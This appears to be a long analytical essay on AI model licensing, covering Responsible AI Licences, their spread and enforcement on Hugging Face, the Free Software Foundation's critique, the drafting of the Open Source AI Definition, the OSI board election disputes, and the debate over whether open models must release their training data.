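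McDuff and colleagues also argue that developers know things about their models that legislators do not. A translation model that makes many mistakes is fine for holiday postcards but dangerous for prescriptions. A law about translation software in general cannot easily distinguish between these uses, but the model's developer can. This seems a better argument than the claim that developers have superior morals. However, a warning in the documentation would convey the same information without forbidding anything. Microsoft did roughly this with its Phi models, which it released under an open-source licence with guidance to take care in high-risk settings.

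A RAIL lists forbidden uses and makes everyone who passes the model on include the list. Suppose a company fine-tunes BLOOM to summarise medical notes and supplies the result to a hospital. The company may charge for its model and write its own licence, but that licence has to contain at least BLOOM's restrictions. If the hospital adapts the model again and gives it to a clinic, the clinic receives the restrictions too. Anyone who merges two models with different lists would probably have to respect both. If the licences forbid the sets of uses $R_1$ and $R_2$, the merged model's licence has to forbid at least

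$$R_1 \cup R_2.$$

The list can therefore grow but never shrink as developers build new models from earlier ones. Copyleft uses the same legal technique to pass on permissions.

OpenRAIL licences allow any use, commercial or not, that they don't specifically prohibit. Other RAILs limit the model to research or add commercial terms. The organisation Responsible AI Licenses calls OpenRAILs "open" but states that they are not open source under the OSI's definition. This is clearly right, because many RAILs ban entire fields, such as warfare and law enforcement, whereas the Hippocratic License arguably bans only activities. BLOOM would therefore have needed a different licence to meet the Open Source AI Definition.

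The lists support some of the critics' fears. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, May 2025) examined 308 licences that people had made with an online generator. The generator puts ten restrictions in every licence and offers fifteen more, which allows $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ different lists. One of the compulsory ten forbids use for "administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration, or asylum processes", and gives predicting crimes as an example. Read literally, this would stop a charity from using a model to help refugees with their asylum forms. In practice the lists vary less than they could, because about half of the generator's users kept the standard set and the best-known licences use similar wording.

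### How many models use them

The table gives McDuff and colleagues' counts for Hugging Face. The shares are percentages of the models that have a licence, and the 2025 number is an estimate based on the published percentage.

| Date | Models with a RAIL | Share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 | 12.1% |

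The number of models under licences that restrict use nearly doubled after January 2024, while their share halved. The 2025 study counted any licence with behavioural restrictions, whereas the earlier figure left out 3,566 models under Meta's Llama 2 licence, so a change of definition does not explain the fall. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified licences differently and put 19% of licensed models under machine-learning licences with use restrictions in April 2025, which is still below the peak.

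These figures are also weaker evidence of developers' opinions than they appear. In January 2024, RAILs were most common among models that turn text into images, because Stable Diffusion, a very popular one, had such a licence. Anyone who published a fine-tuned version had to keep the restrictions, so thousands of the models in the table may reflect a single decision by Stable Diffusion's developers. They later switched to an open-source licence and then back to a RAIL. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, an early example of a wider move towards permissive terms.

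McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences forbid unethical uses.

### The Free Software Foundation's statement of April 2026

The Free Software Foundation's licensing and compliance manager responded to the RAIL movement in April 2026. On 23 April, wxie (2026) reposted a summary of the statement in *RAIL*. According to the summary, any licence that denies users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical", including RAILs.

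Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reproduces part of the Foundation's reasoning. The Foundation argues that RAILs do not require developers to release what users need to control their own computing, including the complete training inputs, the training settings and the source code. A developer can therefore withhold all of these and still advertise a model as responsible. The Foundation says a ban on harmful uses also keeps people from using a program for the common good. To reduce injustice, it recommends public support for free tools, strong copyleft licences, and giving copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce copyleft.

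The complaint about missing components is a fair criticism of marketing, but it is not specific to RAILs. The MIT licence does not require anyone to publish training data or source code either, and the Foundation accepts it as a free licence, so only the use restriction makes a RAIL non-free.

Commenters on Slashdot objected that copyleft is a restriction too. The usual answer is that copyleft sets conditions on sharing a program, while a RAIL limits what people may do with it in private. This also makes copyleft easier to enforce. If a company sells a device containing GPL software without the source code, the devices on sale are evidence of the violation, but a company that screens job applicants with a model whose licence forbids it may leave no public evidence.

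### The other RAIL

The OSI's archives contain a review of the "Restricted Artificial Intelligence License", which shares the abbreviation RAIL with the Responsible AI Licences. Emanuele De Boni, a software engineer, submitted it on 17 April 2023. It was meant to protect ordinary software from AI by forbidding AI "entities" to use, copy or modify it, whereas a Responsible AI Licence limits what people do with AI.

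*License-review Digest, Vol 117, Issue 2* (Maffulli, 2023) contains three replies, all sent within a day. Carlo Piana, a licensing expert and OSI board member writing in a personal capacity, found the text "directly against #5 and #6" and suggested that legislation had a better chance of improving how people handle AI. Simon Phipps thought the OSI should reject it automatically because it was a manifesto for altering other licences and there was no complete text to judge. Thorsten Glaser considered existing licences sufficient and said that anything stricter would restrict use by the AI's operator.

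De Boni replied that criteria 5 and 6 protect persons, and that an autonomous agent is not a person. Glaser had already addressed this objection in his message, arguing that an agent has an operator, so a ban on the agent limits what the operator can do. On 20 April, Stefano Maffulli of the OSI moved the conversation to the general discussion list, judging it off-topic. The exchange produced no formal decision, so the OSI's view of Responsible AI Licences has to be inferred from its definitions.

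### Who can detect a breach, and who can sue

A use restriction can prevent harm only if people obey it voluntarily or fear the consequences of breaking it. For them to fear the consequences, somebody has to notice the breach and be able to act on it.

A university group that publishes a model currently has little chance of learning whether strangers break its licence. When a hospital runs a model on its own computers, patient records stay private, but the developer also can't see how the hospital uses the model. Software can search public code for the names of restricted models, but it can't tell whether someone is using one to write advertisements or to harass a neighbour. McDuff and colleagues, who support RAILs, describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". They hope that watermarks in a model's output or fingerprints in its weights will eventually help developers trace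 misuse.

If a breach does come to light, the licensor has the right to enforce the licence. A court could order the user to stop using the model and pay damages. Even if the licence forbids fake pornographic videos, someone whose face appears in one is not a party to the licence and would normally have to rely on other laws. The developer could sue, but may have lost nothing and may not have money for lawyers. The claim is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether copyright protects weights. Without copyright, it would depend on a contract with a user the developer may never have met. Mitchell and the lawyer Kate Downing both found gaps in the RAILs' provisions for enforcement. Courts had still not tested the restrictions when McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025.

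The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'*, part of a handbook for researchers, also warns that someone might use the restrictions to bring abusive claims against well-meaning organisations, as has happened with other open licences.

### What happens to the restrictions in practice

To trace licences from models into applications, Jewitt and colleagues took 9,112 popular models on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python programs that named them, and checked that each program ran the model rather than only mentioning it in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, permissive terms had replaced restrictive ones. When the model had a use-restricted machine-learning licence, the application had a licence of the same kind in only 0.4% of links.

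The second figure probably overstates the number of breaches. A RAIL lets a developer put an application's own code under another licence, provided that the model's restrictions stay with the model. Many of these programs may contain no weights, only code that downloads them from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. It is debatable whether such a program distributes the model. Even so, someone who installs the application sees an MIT licence and may never learn that the model it uses has a list of forbidden uses.

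Fine-tuned models are a clearer test, since whoever publishes one is distributing a modified copy of the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared models with their descendants in a collection of 1.86 million models. Licences tended to become more permissive from one generation to the next, at times against the terms of the original model. For example, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tended to have descendants labelled Apache 2.0. Some of this may be carelessness, because uploaders label their own models. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the community's preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply with licences. If so, the norms the OSI promotes may be weakening use restrictions even where developers have chosen them.

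Both studies show that licence restrictions often aren't passed on to derivative models, so many people further down the chain have no chance to obey them. Neither study measured harm, and whether a developer keeps a RAIL's terms does not show whether they use the model harmfully.

The reported use of Llama by the Chinese military is a different kind of failure, because Meta's ban was explicit and Meta can afford lawyers. Özcan and colleagues treat the case, which they describe as alleged, as evidence that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms. This is hard to dispute for a foreign army, which can download the model and is beyond the power of any court Meta could use. A permissive licence would have given it the same file. The Hippocratic License's website includes a similar concession about governments that abuse human rights. But the case is not evidence that Llama gave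 the military anything it lacked. It also can't be used to estimate how many companies obeyed the ban, since nobody reports on military contractors that chose another model because of the licence.

Licences are not much easier to enforce against individuals who want to do harm. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) describes interviews with programmers who were building a free tool for deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. One said that they could not stop people from using it in ways they disagreed with. Most deepfakes found online are pornography made without the woman's consent, and the people who make them can stay anonymous.

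The case for use restrictions is strongest for companies. The same article, in a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Ethical (open) source (licenses)*, accepts that anonymous users may ignore a licence but reports that technology companies' lawyers care very much about what it says. McDuff and colleagues likewise expect restrictions to deter companies even without aggressive enforcement. This is plausible, given how many employers require a legal review of unfamiliar licences, though neither source measures the effect. The Hippocratic License's website claims only that the licence adds "friction", meaning that a contractor such as Palantir would have to spend more to do the same work for ICE. A RAIL could similarly cost a firm that sells crime-prediction software to the police money, because the firm is identifiable, has assets and has customers who may ask about its licences. But the firm could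 avoid this by choosing one of the many capable models without restrictions.

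## How was the Open Source AI Definition written, and what does it require?

When the Open Source Initiative (OSI) turned to AI, it kept its existing rule against use restrictions. Deciding what AI developers should have to share was harder. Criterion 2 of the Open Source Definition requires source code in the "preferred form" for making changes, and nobody could say what that form was for a model. The OSI worked on the problem from 2022 until October 2024, when it published the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

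### A deadline and two conditions

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) started with a podcast and panel discussions. In early 2023 it proposed a drafting process like the one behind the third version of the GPL. The process would run through 2024 and finish in 2025. According to the OSI's report on the process, the organization's partners all thought this was too slow. They worried that "open source AI" would become a generic term with no clear meaning. They also feared that regulators in the European Union, whose AI Act exempts open-source AI from some duties, would write their own definition without consulting the community.

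The OSI's board therefore set a deadline of October 2024 and added two conditions. The definition needed the support of people who build, deploy and use AI systems, and of people affected by them. It also had to come with examples of existing systems that satisfied it. This second condition ruled out, before drafting began, any standard so strict that no existing system could meet it, however good the case for it.

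A consultancy called Do Big Good managed the drafting from autumn 2023, and more than 50 volunteers from about 30 countries took part. Workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms to AI, and their wording remains in the final text. Agreeing on what people need to exercise those freedoms was harder. In *Report on working group recommendations*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one of the organisers recalled months of circular discussion about licences, datasets, privacy and copyright. To get past this, the OSI asked small groups of volunteers to examine real systems.

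### The vote on components

In early 2024 the OSI set up four groups, with 32 members in all. Each group studied one system:

- Pythia, a family of language models that the non-profit EleutherAI released with its data under a permissive licence
- BLOOM, which came with plenty of detail but a Responsible AI Licence
- Llama 2, a commercial model from Meta with a restrictive licence and less documentation
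- OpenCV, an open-source library for computer vision, which the OSI included as an example from outside generative AI

The groups included people who had worked on the systems. Two Meta employees were in the Llama 2 group, and three people from EleutherAI were in the Pythia group.

Members received a list of components from an early version of the Model Openness Framework. For each component, they put their initials next to every freedom they thought required it, so one member could give a component up to four votes. An organiser added up the votes from all four groups and graded each component by comparing its total with the average.

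| Grade | Components |
|---|---|
| Required | Code for training, validation and testing; code for running the model; architecture; parameters; supporting libraries and tools |
| Likely required | Code for preparing the data |
| Maybe required | Datasets for training and for testing; instructions for using the system; research paper |
| Likely not required | Code for evaluation; datasets for validation and benchmarking; model card; any other documentation of the data |
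| Not required | Data card; technical report; evaluation results; sample outputs; several others |

The next draft, version 0.0.6, required only the components in the "likely required" category or above, so developers did not have to release their training datasets. The organiser explained the cutoff on the forum by saying that votes dropped sharply at that point. The OSI's later report describes the cutoff as arbitrary and says that its purpose was to test a hypothesis. The members had voted only on the components, not on the cutoff.

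The scoring method was also flawed because it added up votes across the four freedoms. The definition promises all four, so any component essential for one of them ought to be required. But if all 32 members had thought a component essential for studying a system and irrelevant to the other freedoms, it would have received 32 votes. A component that only 12 members thought essential, but for all four freedoms, would have received 48 and ranked higher.

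This probably affected training data more than anything else. One critic counted the votes by hand and found 28 for training datasets, of which 15 were for studying a system, six each for using and modifying it, and one for sharing it. More than half of these votes were therefore for study, a freedom that the total underweighted, although 15 votes from groups with 32 members is still not a majority.

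The same critic argued that training data had scored higher than the training code that the OSI classed as "required". Part of the disagreement was about the Llama 2 group, whose spreadsheet was the only one that allowed votes of minus one. A participant in the forum thread *We heard you* complained that this let one group cancel votes from the rest. The OSI called the difference an oversight, recounted without the negative votes and reported the same grades.

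### Leaving out the data without letting in Llama

The OSI now had to test its working hypothesis that a definition that did not require the training dataset would still include Pythia while excluding Llama, Grok and Microsoft's Phi. Pythia was important because its dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, so a definition that required developers to share their data might have excluded a project that nearly everyone involved considered open. One forum participant pointed out that Pythia would fail if the OSI required open-source data, because its dataset contained material without an open licence.

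Volunteers tested the hypothesis in the spring and summer of 2024. They reviewed 13 systems whose developers described them as open, using drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. The OSI published these results:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia; Olmo; Amber and CrystalCoder, from the research project LLM360; Google's T5 |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM; StarCoder2, from the BigCode project; Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi |
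| Failed | Llama 2; Grok; Phi-2; Mistral's Mixtral |

The hypothesis appeared to hold. Llama 2 was not a very demanding test, because its use restrictions would have disqualified it regardless of the definition's data requirements. Phi-2 and Mixtral were more informative because their developers had released them under permissive licences, so they would have met a definition based only on the licence. They failed because components were missing, which suggests that a definition can exclude typical open-weight models without requiring the dataset.

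The results are weaker as evidence that the OSI drew the line in the right place. The OSI already had a good idea of which models it wanted on each side, and it chose a line that might separate them. Separating them shows that the definition matches those expectations, but people who thought Pythia should pass because it shares its data could have accepted the same results.

The reviews were also patchy. Most volunteers could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed. The only reviewer of LLM360's models worked for LLM360, and three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI. Arctic, OpenCV and Viking were on the list of systems under review but have no published result, while StarCoder2 has a result but was not on the list.

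The OSI gives these difficulties as a reason for not reviewing individual AI systems. This is understandable for a small organisation, but it does not fit the definition very well. *Draft v.0.0.8 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* explained that the OSI could not judge machine-learning systems by their licences alone, because people need a complex combination of components to modify them. The definition therefore depends on those components, but the OSI does not check whether a developer has supplied them.

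### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative announced version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must grant the four freedoms and provide the preferred form for making changes to the system. For machine learning, that form consists of data information, code and parameters.

**Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The text neither defines that phrase nor says who decides whether the detail is sufficient, but it does list what the developer has to provide:

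1. a complete description of all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, covering where it came from, what it contains, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it
2. a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it
3. a list of all training data that people can get from third parties, even if they have to pay

Suppose a hospital trains a model on published medical papers, a textbook collection it bought, and its own patients' notes. It lists the papers and where to find them, and names the company that sells the textbooks. It keeps the notes private but describes them, including which kinds of patients they cover, how staff labelled them and how software removed the names. Another hospital could then collect similar notes from its own patients and train its own model. That model would not have the same weights, but it might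 work about as well, which seems to be what "substantially equivalent" means.

The Open Source Initiative's FAQ goes further than the definition. It divides training data into four classes: open, public, obtainable and unshareable. It says developers must share open data, which anyone may copy, change and pass on, while the definition only requires them to list it. A developer that trained on freely licensed encyclopaedia articles and published only their web addresses would seem to satisfy the definition but not the FAQ.

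**Code.** The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system under OSI-approved licences. This includes the code that processed and filtered the data, the training settings, and tools such as the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads. The software definition never required developers to release compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. The OSI explains that compilers are standardised and easy to find, whereas each developer's training code is different.

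**Parameters.** The developer must release the weights. The definition gives checkpoints and the final state of the optimiser (the software that adjusted the weights during training) only as examples of what a release "might include", so a developer that publishes only the finished weights can still meet this requirement.

The code needs an OSI-approved licence, but the parameters and the data information need only OSI-approved "terms". The OSI chose the broader word because it did not know whether a licence was the right legal instrument for weights. It still expects an explicit statement that everyone is free to use the weights. The terms may include copyleft. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* criticises this part for avoiding the question of what a standard for sharing weights should look like.

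The same requirements apply to individual parts of a system. To call its weights "open source," a developer must also publish the data information and the code used to produce them.

The OSI made the text stricter shortly before publishing it. The release candidate, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*, required a "detailed" description of the training data, while version 1.0 requires a "complete" one. Version 1.0 also explicitly requires the developer to explain its filtering methods and release the code for them. The volunteers worked from much earlier drafts, so the five models they passed may not meet the final wording.

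### Olmo and Kimi K3.1 Pro against the definition

Ai2's Olmo models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are both free to download, but they meet the OSAID's requirements to very different degrees. The table is based on the assumption that Moonshot's release is "open-weight" in the usual sense, meaning that it contains the weights and whatever people need to run them.

| Requirement | Olmo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
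|---|---|---|
| Freedom to use, study, modify and share for any purpose | Met; Ai2 does not restrict use | Unclear; Moonshot wrote its own licence, which would need the OSI's approval |
| Complete description of the training data | Met, if Ai2's documentation covers collection and filtering | Not met |
| Lists of public and third-party data | Met; Ai2 publishes the data itself | Not met |
| Code for preparing the data and training the model | Met | Not met |
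| Architecture and code for running the model | Met | Met |
| Weights | Met | Met as to availability; the terms would need approval |
| Overall | Passes | Fails |

Olmo does more than the definition requires. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) says that Ai2 develops it entirely on open datasets, so nobody has to reconstruct the data from a description. Ai2 still has to document what it removed and why, because the published datasets show only what it kept.

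Kimi would fail the Open Source AI Definition even if Moonshot switched to the MIT licence, because the data information and training code would still be missing. In the same report, the OSI describes open source as a threshold that a system either meets or doesn't, so releasing the weights doesn't make Kimi partly open source. Mozilla's survey of open releases showed that missing information about training data is typical.

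To meet version 1.0 of the definition, Moonshot would have to describe how it cut hacking data before the release and publish the filtering code. Researchers could then check whether the cut was as thorough as Moonshot suggests, but anyone who wanted to put the material back would also learn what to look for.

### Why the text does not mention safety

The OSI discussed safety while preparing the definition. One episode of its 2022 podcast was about restrictions to curb the abuse of AI, and a 2023 webinar covered whether OpenRAIL licences should count as open source. The report on the first phase included the question of what policies were needed to protect people from harm.

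The drafters then set safety aside. An early draft said that the four freedoms would help people build AI systems that were, among other things, secure and safe. A later draft mentioned only reliable and transparent systems. A participant noted in *Open-washing and unspoken assumptions of OSS* that the drafts up to version 0.0.7 stated that ethical, trustworthy and responsible AI was out of scope. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 29 April 2024 announced that this statement had moved to a separate list of questions and answers, which left nothing about safety in the definition itself.

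In those answers, the OSI says that responsible development is a separate conversation, which should include government regulation, and that the definition does not stop developers from acting responsibly. InfoQ's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024) reported that some people in the industry questioned the definition's focus, particularly its lack of safety and ethical considerations.

The OSI's position is consistent with how it treats software. A program full of security holes can be open source, and few people think the licence list should warn them about it. The definition also mostly leaves room for caution. A developer can filter its data, test a model for a year before releasing it, or decide not to release it at all. But the definition does not allow the licence to forbid harmful uses. Open Future observes that the OSI thereby implicitly took a position on Responsible AI Licences. A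 developer that considers such a licence part of acting responsibly cannot use it and still call its model open source under the definition.

In its 2025 report, the OSI argues that its requirements have safety benefits because people who build on a model need information about the training data to check for bias, safety risks and deliberate tampering. This may well be true of some checks, but it is an argument for transparency and does not help to decide whether a particular model's weights are safe to publish.

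### Objections to the process

Some of the earliest complaints were about the choice of systems. Forum participants asked why the OSI was studying Llama 2 and BLOOM, whose licences could never qualify, rather than a Mistral model with an Apache 2.0 licence. One of them, the lawyer Richard Fontana, wondered whether the OSI was preparing to accept restrictive licences. The OSI replied that at that stage it was only trying to identify the necessary components, so the licences didn't matter. It added that all four groups had voted similarly, and that it saw little to gain from studying more systems before the deadline.

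Fontana's suspicion proved unfounded, since the final definition excludes restrictive licences. The complaint about the sample was more reasonable, because three of the four groups studied language models, and in 2025 the OSI was still asking for more input from developers in biotechnology, medicine and computer vision.

Other critics objected to deciding a technical question by a vote, and thought that the OSI had chosen the voters badly. The OSI estimates that 31% of the volunteers developed open-source AI and 90% were end users, with many people in more than one category. It had recruited women and people from Africa, Asia and Latin America because earlier technical standards had often left them out. It also described the vote as a signal of priorities that people could criticise on the forum. This is a good defence of consulting widely, but a less convincing defence of the grades, since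 the requirements in the next draft followed directly from them.

In a forum reply to the Open Source Initiative's *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024), a critic argued that the definition must require training data, because the OSI accepts that the data is important for studying a system and studying is one of the four freedoms. The OSI answers that requiring the release of all data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

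Some companies told the OSI that the process moved too fast for them to get an official position approved internally. The OSI later conceded most of the criticism. In its list of lessons, it wrote that the pace sometimes hindered consensus, that some people misunderstood the vote, and that a longer timetable would have built more trust. It held a workshop in Paris on training data, the most contentious issue, on 10 and 11 October 2024, less than three weeks before it released the definition. The resulting white paper was never meant to change the definition.

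Supporters of the definition at launch included the Mozilla Foundation, Bloomberg, the Linux company SUSE, and EleutherAI and LLM360, whose models had passed. No developer whose models had failed was on the launch list. Some supporters had reservations. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* called the spirit of the text sensible but said some aspects needed further work.

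The OSI presented version 1.0 as a starting point that it could revise. A year later, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reported that Perens, who wrote the original software definition, was still not persuaded. Critics mainly complained that the AI definition did not require open training data, that "open source" might not be a suitable term for AI, and that using the term for AI would weaken its meaning elsewhere.

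### The 2025 board election

In March 2025 the OSI held elections for three seats on its board, which gave opponents of the OSAID a chance to try to change it from inside. Fontana, a former director, and Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, ran on a joint platform whose main proposal was to repeal the OSAID.

A third opponent, the reform supporter Luke Faraone, never reached the ballot. FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025) says that the OSI rejected his nomination as late, and accuses it of inventing the problem. The outlet's coverage is openly hostile to the OSI. But the OSI had also wrongly announced one seat for its affiliated organisations and two for individual members, when there were two for affiliates and one for individuals. According to FOSS Force (2025), Faraone had chosen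 to run for an individual seat to avoid competing with Kuhn for the affiliates' votes.

About an hour after voting closed, the OSI told the 11 candidates who were not already directors to sign its board agreement within 47 hours. The agreement requires directors to "support publicly all Board decisions", even those that divided the board. A director trying to repeal the OSAID would therefore have had to support it in public. Fontana and Kuhn crossed out the clause and signed the rest. Another candidate, Bentley Hensel, signed after the deadline. The OSI excluded all three before it counted the votes.

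In Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, the OSI's chair, Tracy Hinds, said the agreement had existed in the same form for five years, and that Fontana and Kuhn had made themselves ineligible by refusing to sign it. The OSI's executive director, Stefano Maffulli, said the organization had heard during the voting that some candidates did not intend to sign. But Kuhn (2025), in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, wrote that Hinds had told candidates at their orientation that they would have to sign only if they won.

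The OSI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether a winner would accept the board's rules. But it could have asked candidates before the election, or counted the votes and then rejected any winner who refused, since the results were only advisory. In an April update to the Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), the board said it would in future check candidates' eligibility before voting and ask them to sign an agreement when they were nominated.

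Carlo Piana, who had helped write the OSAID, and Ruth Suehle won the affiliate seats, and McCoy Smith won the individual seat. In *A Vision for OSI's Future*, another candidate agreed with Piana that it was best to defend the definition and, if necessary, mend it.

Two free-software advocates, Ian Kelling and Aaron Wolf, organised a petition for a full count of the votes. Without one, nobody can tell whether the voters wanted to repeal the OSAID. Even a full count would be weak evidence of what developers in general think, because the OSI received only 148 valid ballots from individual members and 47 from affiliates.

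In January 2026 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) cancelled that spring's board election. Its *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) says that the experiment with elections had not produced the results the OSI hoped for. A passage quoted in LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) calls the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable" and says that a working group would recommend improvements by September.

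LWN readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One said a dissatisfied public could always ignore the OSI and listen to groups that release code, such as Debian. Another replied that governments and large companies were less likely to do so. If the second reader is right, the OSI can lose the confidence of many programmers and still influence what "open source AI" means in law and business.

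### The 2026 salons

The OSI returned to the definition in autumn 2026 with a series of meetings called salons. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) page lists the first two, in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. The OSI invited participants to discuss how the OSAID works in practice and help shape its future. Version 1.0 was still the current text when the OSI wrote about the first salons on 10 November.

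These meetings are much more private than the drafting was. In 2024 the members of the four groups voted under their initials in a public spreadsheet, and anyone could argue with the results on the forum. The salons are small and follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. In *Open Source AI Salon*, its invitation to the first one, the Open Source Initiative asks recipients not to share the registration link.

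The OSI did this because it had concluded that taking feedback only in public put some people at a disadvantage. A company's engineer, for example, may speak more freely when nobody can quote them by name. But if the OSI changes what developers must disclose about their data, outsiders will find it harder to learn which companies asked for the change.

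## Must an open model come with its training data?

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) lets a developer keep its training data private if it describes the data fully enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Critics attack this part of the definition more than any other. The dispute is partly about what people can do with a model when they don't have its training data. It is also about whether such a model should be called "open source", since a developer may have a good reason to withhold the data and still not deserve the term.

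### Why the OSI accepts a description

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) mainly argues that a developer may have the right to train on data without having the right to publish it. Its 2025 report gives several examples. Patients may let researchers train a medical model on their records but not let the public download the records. EU copyright law permits developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. Copyright also differs between countries (Italy claims copyright in Michelangelo's *David*), so a dataset may be legal to share in one country but not in another. Any very large dataset also contains some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI thinks a model should not lose its open-source status when such material is found.

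The OSI's FAQ adds Indigenous knowledge, which communities often protect under their own rules. In The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Ayah Bdeir, who leads AI strategy at Mozilla, defends the OSAID by pointing out that it requires more information about data than many supposedly open developers provide. BigDATAwire (2024) reads Bdeir as acknowledging that its data clause was a compromise.

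The point about accidental copying seems the strongest. COCO, a popular collection of labelled photographs for training computer-vision models, has an open licence, but the photographs themselves belong to many different people, most of whom did not agree to that licence. Suppose two companies train models on the same photographs, but only one is willing to risk a lawsuit by publishing the collection. If open source required publishing the training data, only that company's model would qualify, although both companies had used the same material in the same way.

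Models can memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes extract those parts from the weights. This weakens the medical example, because if a hospital's notes are too sensitive to publish, the weights of a model trained on them may be too. A small model may not be able to reproduce any patient's notes, but the hospital would have to check before relying on the exception.

The exception also applies well beyond hospitals. The definition does not require a developer to prove that publishing its data was impossible, so a company that wants to keep a dataset from its competitors can use the exception if it describes all the data. The G7 ministers' framework of May 2026 is stricter. According to a summary by jomaris (2026), it lets developers withhold training data only where publishing is legally or technically impossible.

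Other critics accept that some data must stay private but see no reason to call the resulting model open source. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, says that the OSI has a point about medical data and suggests calling such models "open weights". Software is already treated this way. If a hospital cannot publish a program's source code, even for good reasons, the program is not open source.

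The OSI replies that requiring training data would confine open-source AI to a niche. In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a thread on the OSI's forum, a critic calls that reply a straw man. A niche may be an acceptable result, because a definition does not have to include useful products. But "open weights" is a poor name for a model whose developer also published all its code and a complete account of its data, because it would put that developer in the same category as one that published only the weights.

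### What the critics want the data for

In a forum reply to the Open Source Initiative, a critic argues that people will often want to modify a model by removing non-public or non-open material from its training data, which they cannot do without the data. The critic also ran a poll on the "preferred form" for modifying a model, and every vote went to the data. The poll is weak evidence because people who answered a critic's poll during an argument were probably not typical developers.

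The critics also want to inspect what the model learned. *The Missing Third Leg*, another thread on the forum, describes a speech model whose developer published the code and weights under the MIT licence. The developer said it had used 800,000 hours of training data. It released links to other people's datasets and one file of subtitles for a few dozen clips from a late-night television show. Nobody outside the company could verify that figure or check the data for errors. This is a good argument against treating weights and code as sufficient. It is less effective against the final OSAID, because that definition requires a complete description of the data, which a few links and subtitles would hardly provide.

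Their remaining complaint is that withholding the data limits competition. The maker of a model can improve its data and retrain from scratch, while everyone else has to start from weights the maker chose. A company that builds a product on those weights depends on the maker for the next version.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot change

Whether these complaints hold up depends on what people can do with the weights alone. Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset $D$. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the model's total error on the data small:

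$$\theta_D \approx \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{d \in D} L(\theta, d),$$

where $L(\theta, d)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts document $d$. To remove a document $x$ completely, the developer has to repeat the search with every document except $x$, which gives new weights $\theta_{D \setminus \{x\}}$.

Fine-tuning starts from $\theta_D$ and reduces the error on a new and usually much smaller set of examples. This can change the model's behavior greatly and make it less likely to repeat $x$. But $x$ helped shape the starting weights, and fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove its influence.

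| What someone wants to do | With the weights alone | With the data and training code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the model a task, style or subject | Yes, by fine-tuning | Yes, but retraining is rarely worth the cost |
| Correct a known mistake | Often, though related mistakes may remain | Yes, and they can look for the document that caused it |
| Remove a document's influence | They can suppress it, but cannot be sure it is gone | Yes, by retraining without the document |
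| Find out whether test questions were in the training data | Only indirectly, for example from suspiciously good answers | Yes, by searching the data |
| Measure what a particular document taught the model | Only roughly | Yes, by training with and without it |

The description that the OSAID requires gives people something in between. With the lists of public data and the filtering code, researchers could assemble a similar dataset, leave out $x$ and train a new model. But they could not be sure that $x$ caused any difference between the new model and the original, because the datasets would differ in other ways. Web pages also change and disappear, so the lists of addresses become less useful every year.

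The Olmo experiment with inserted facts is an example of research that needs the training data. The researchers had to know that the facts were new to Olmo, which they could check because Ai2 publishes the data. They also had to control the other text the model saw, since forgetting happens while a model trains on something else. Someone with only the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro could add an invented fact by fine-tuning and see how long it lasted. But they would have to guess what text Kimi normally trains on, so they could not tell whether it had learned and forgotten facts the same way during its original training.

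The experiment supports the critics' claim about the freedom to study a model. It supports their claim about modification less strongly, because the researchers added facts but removed none. It also cannot show that a description of the training data is useless. Ai2 uses only open datasets, so a precise list of them, with the processing code, might have let other researchers reconstruct most of what they needed.

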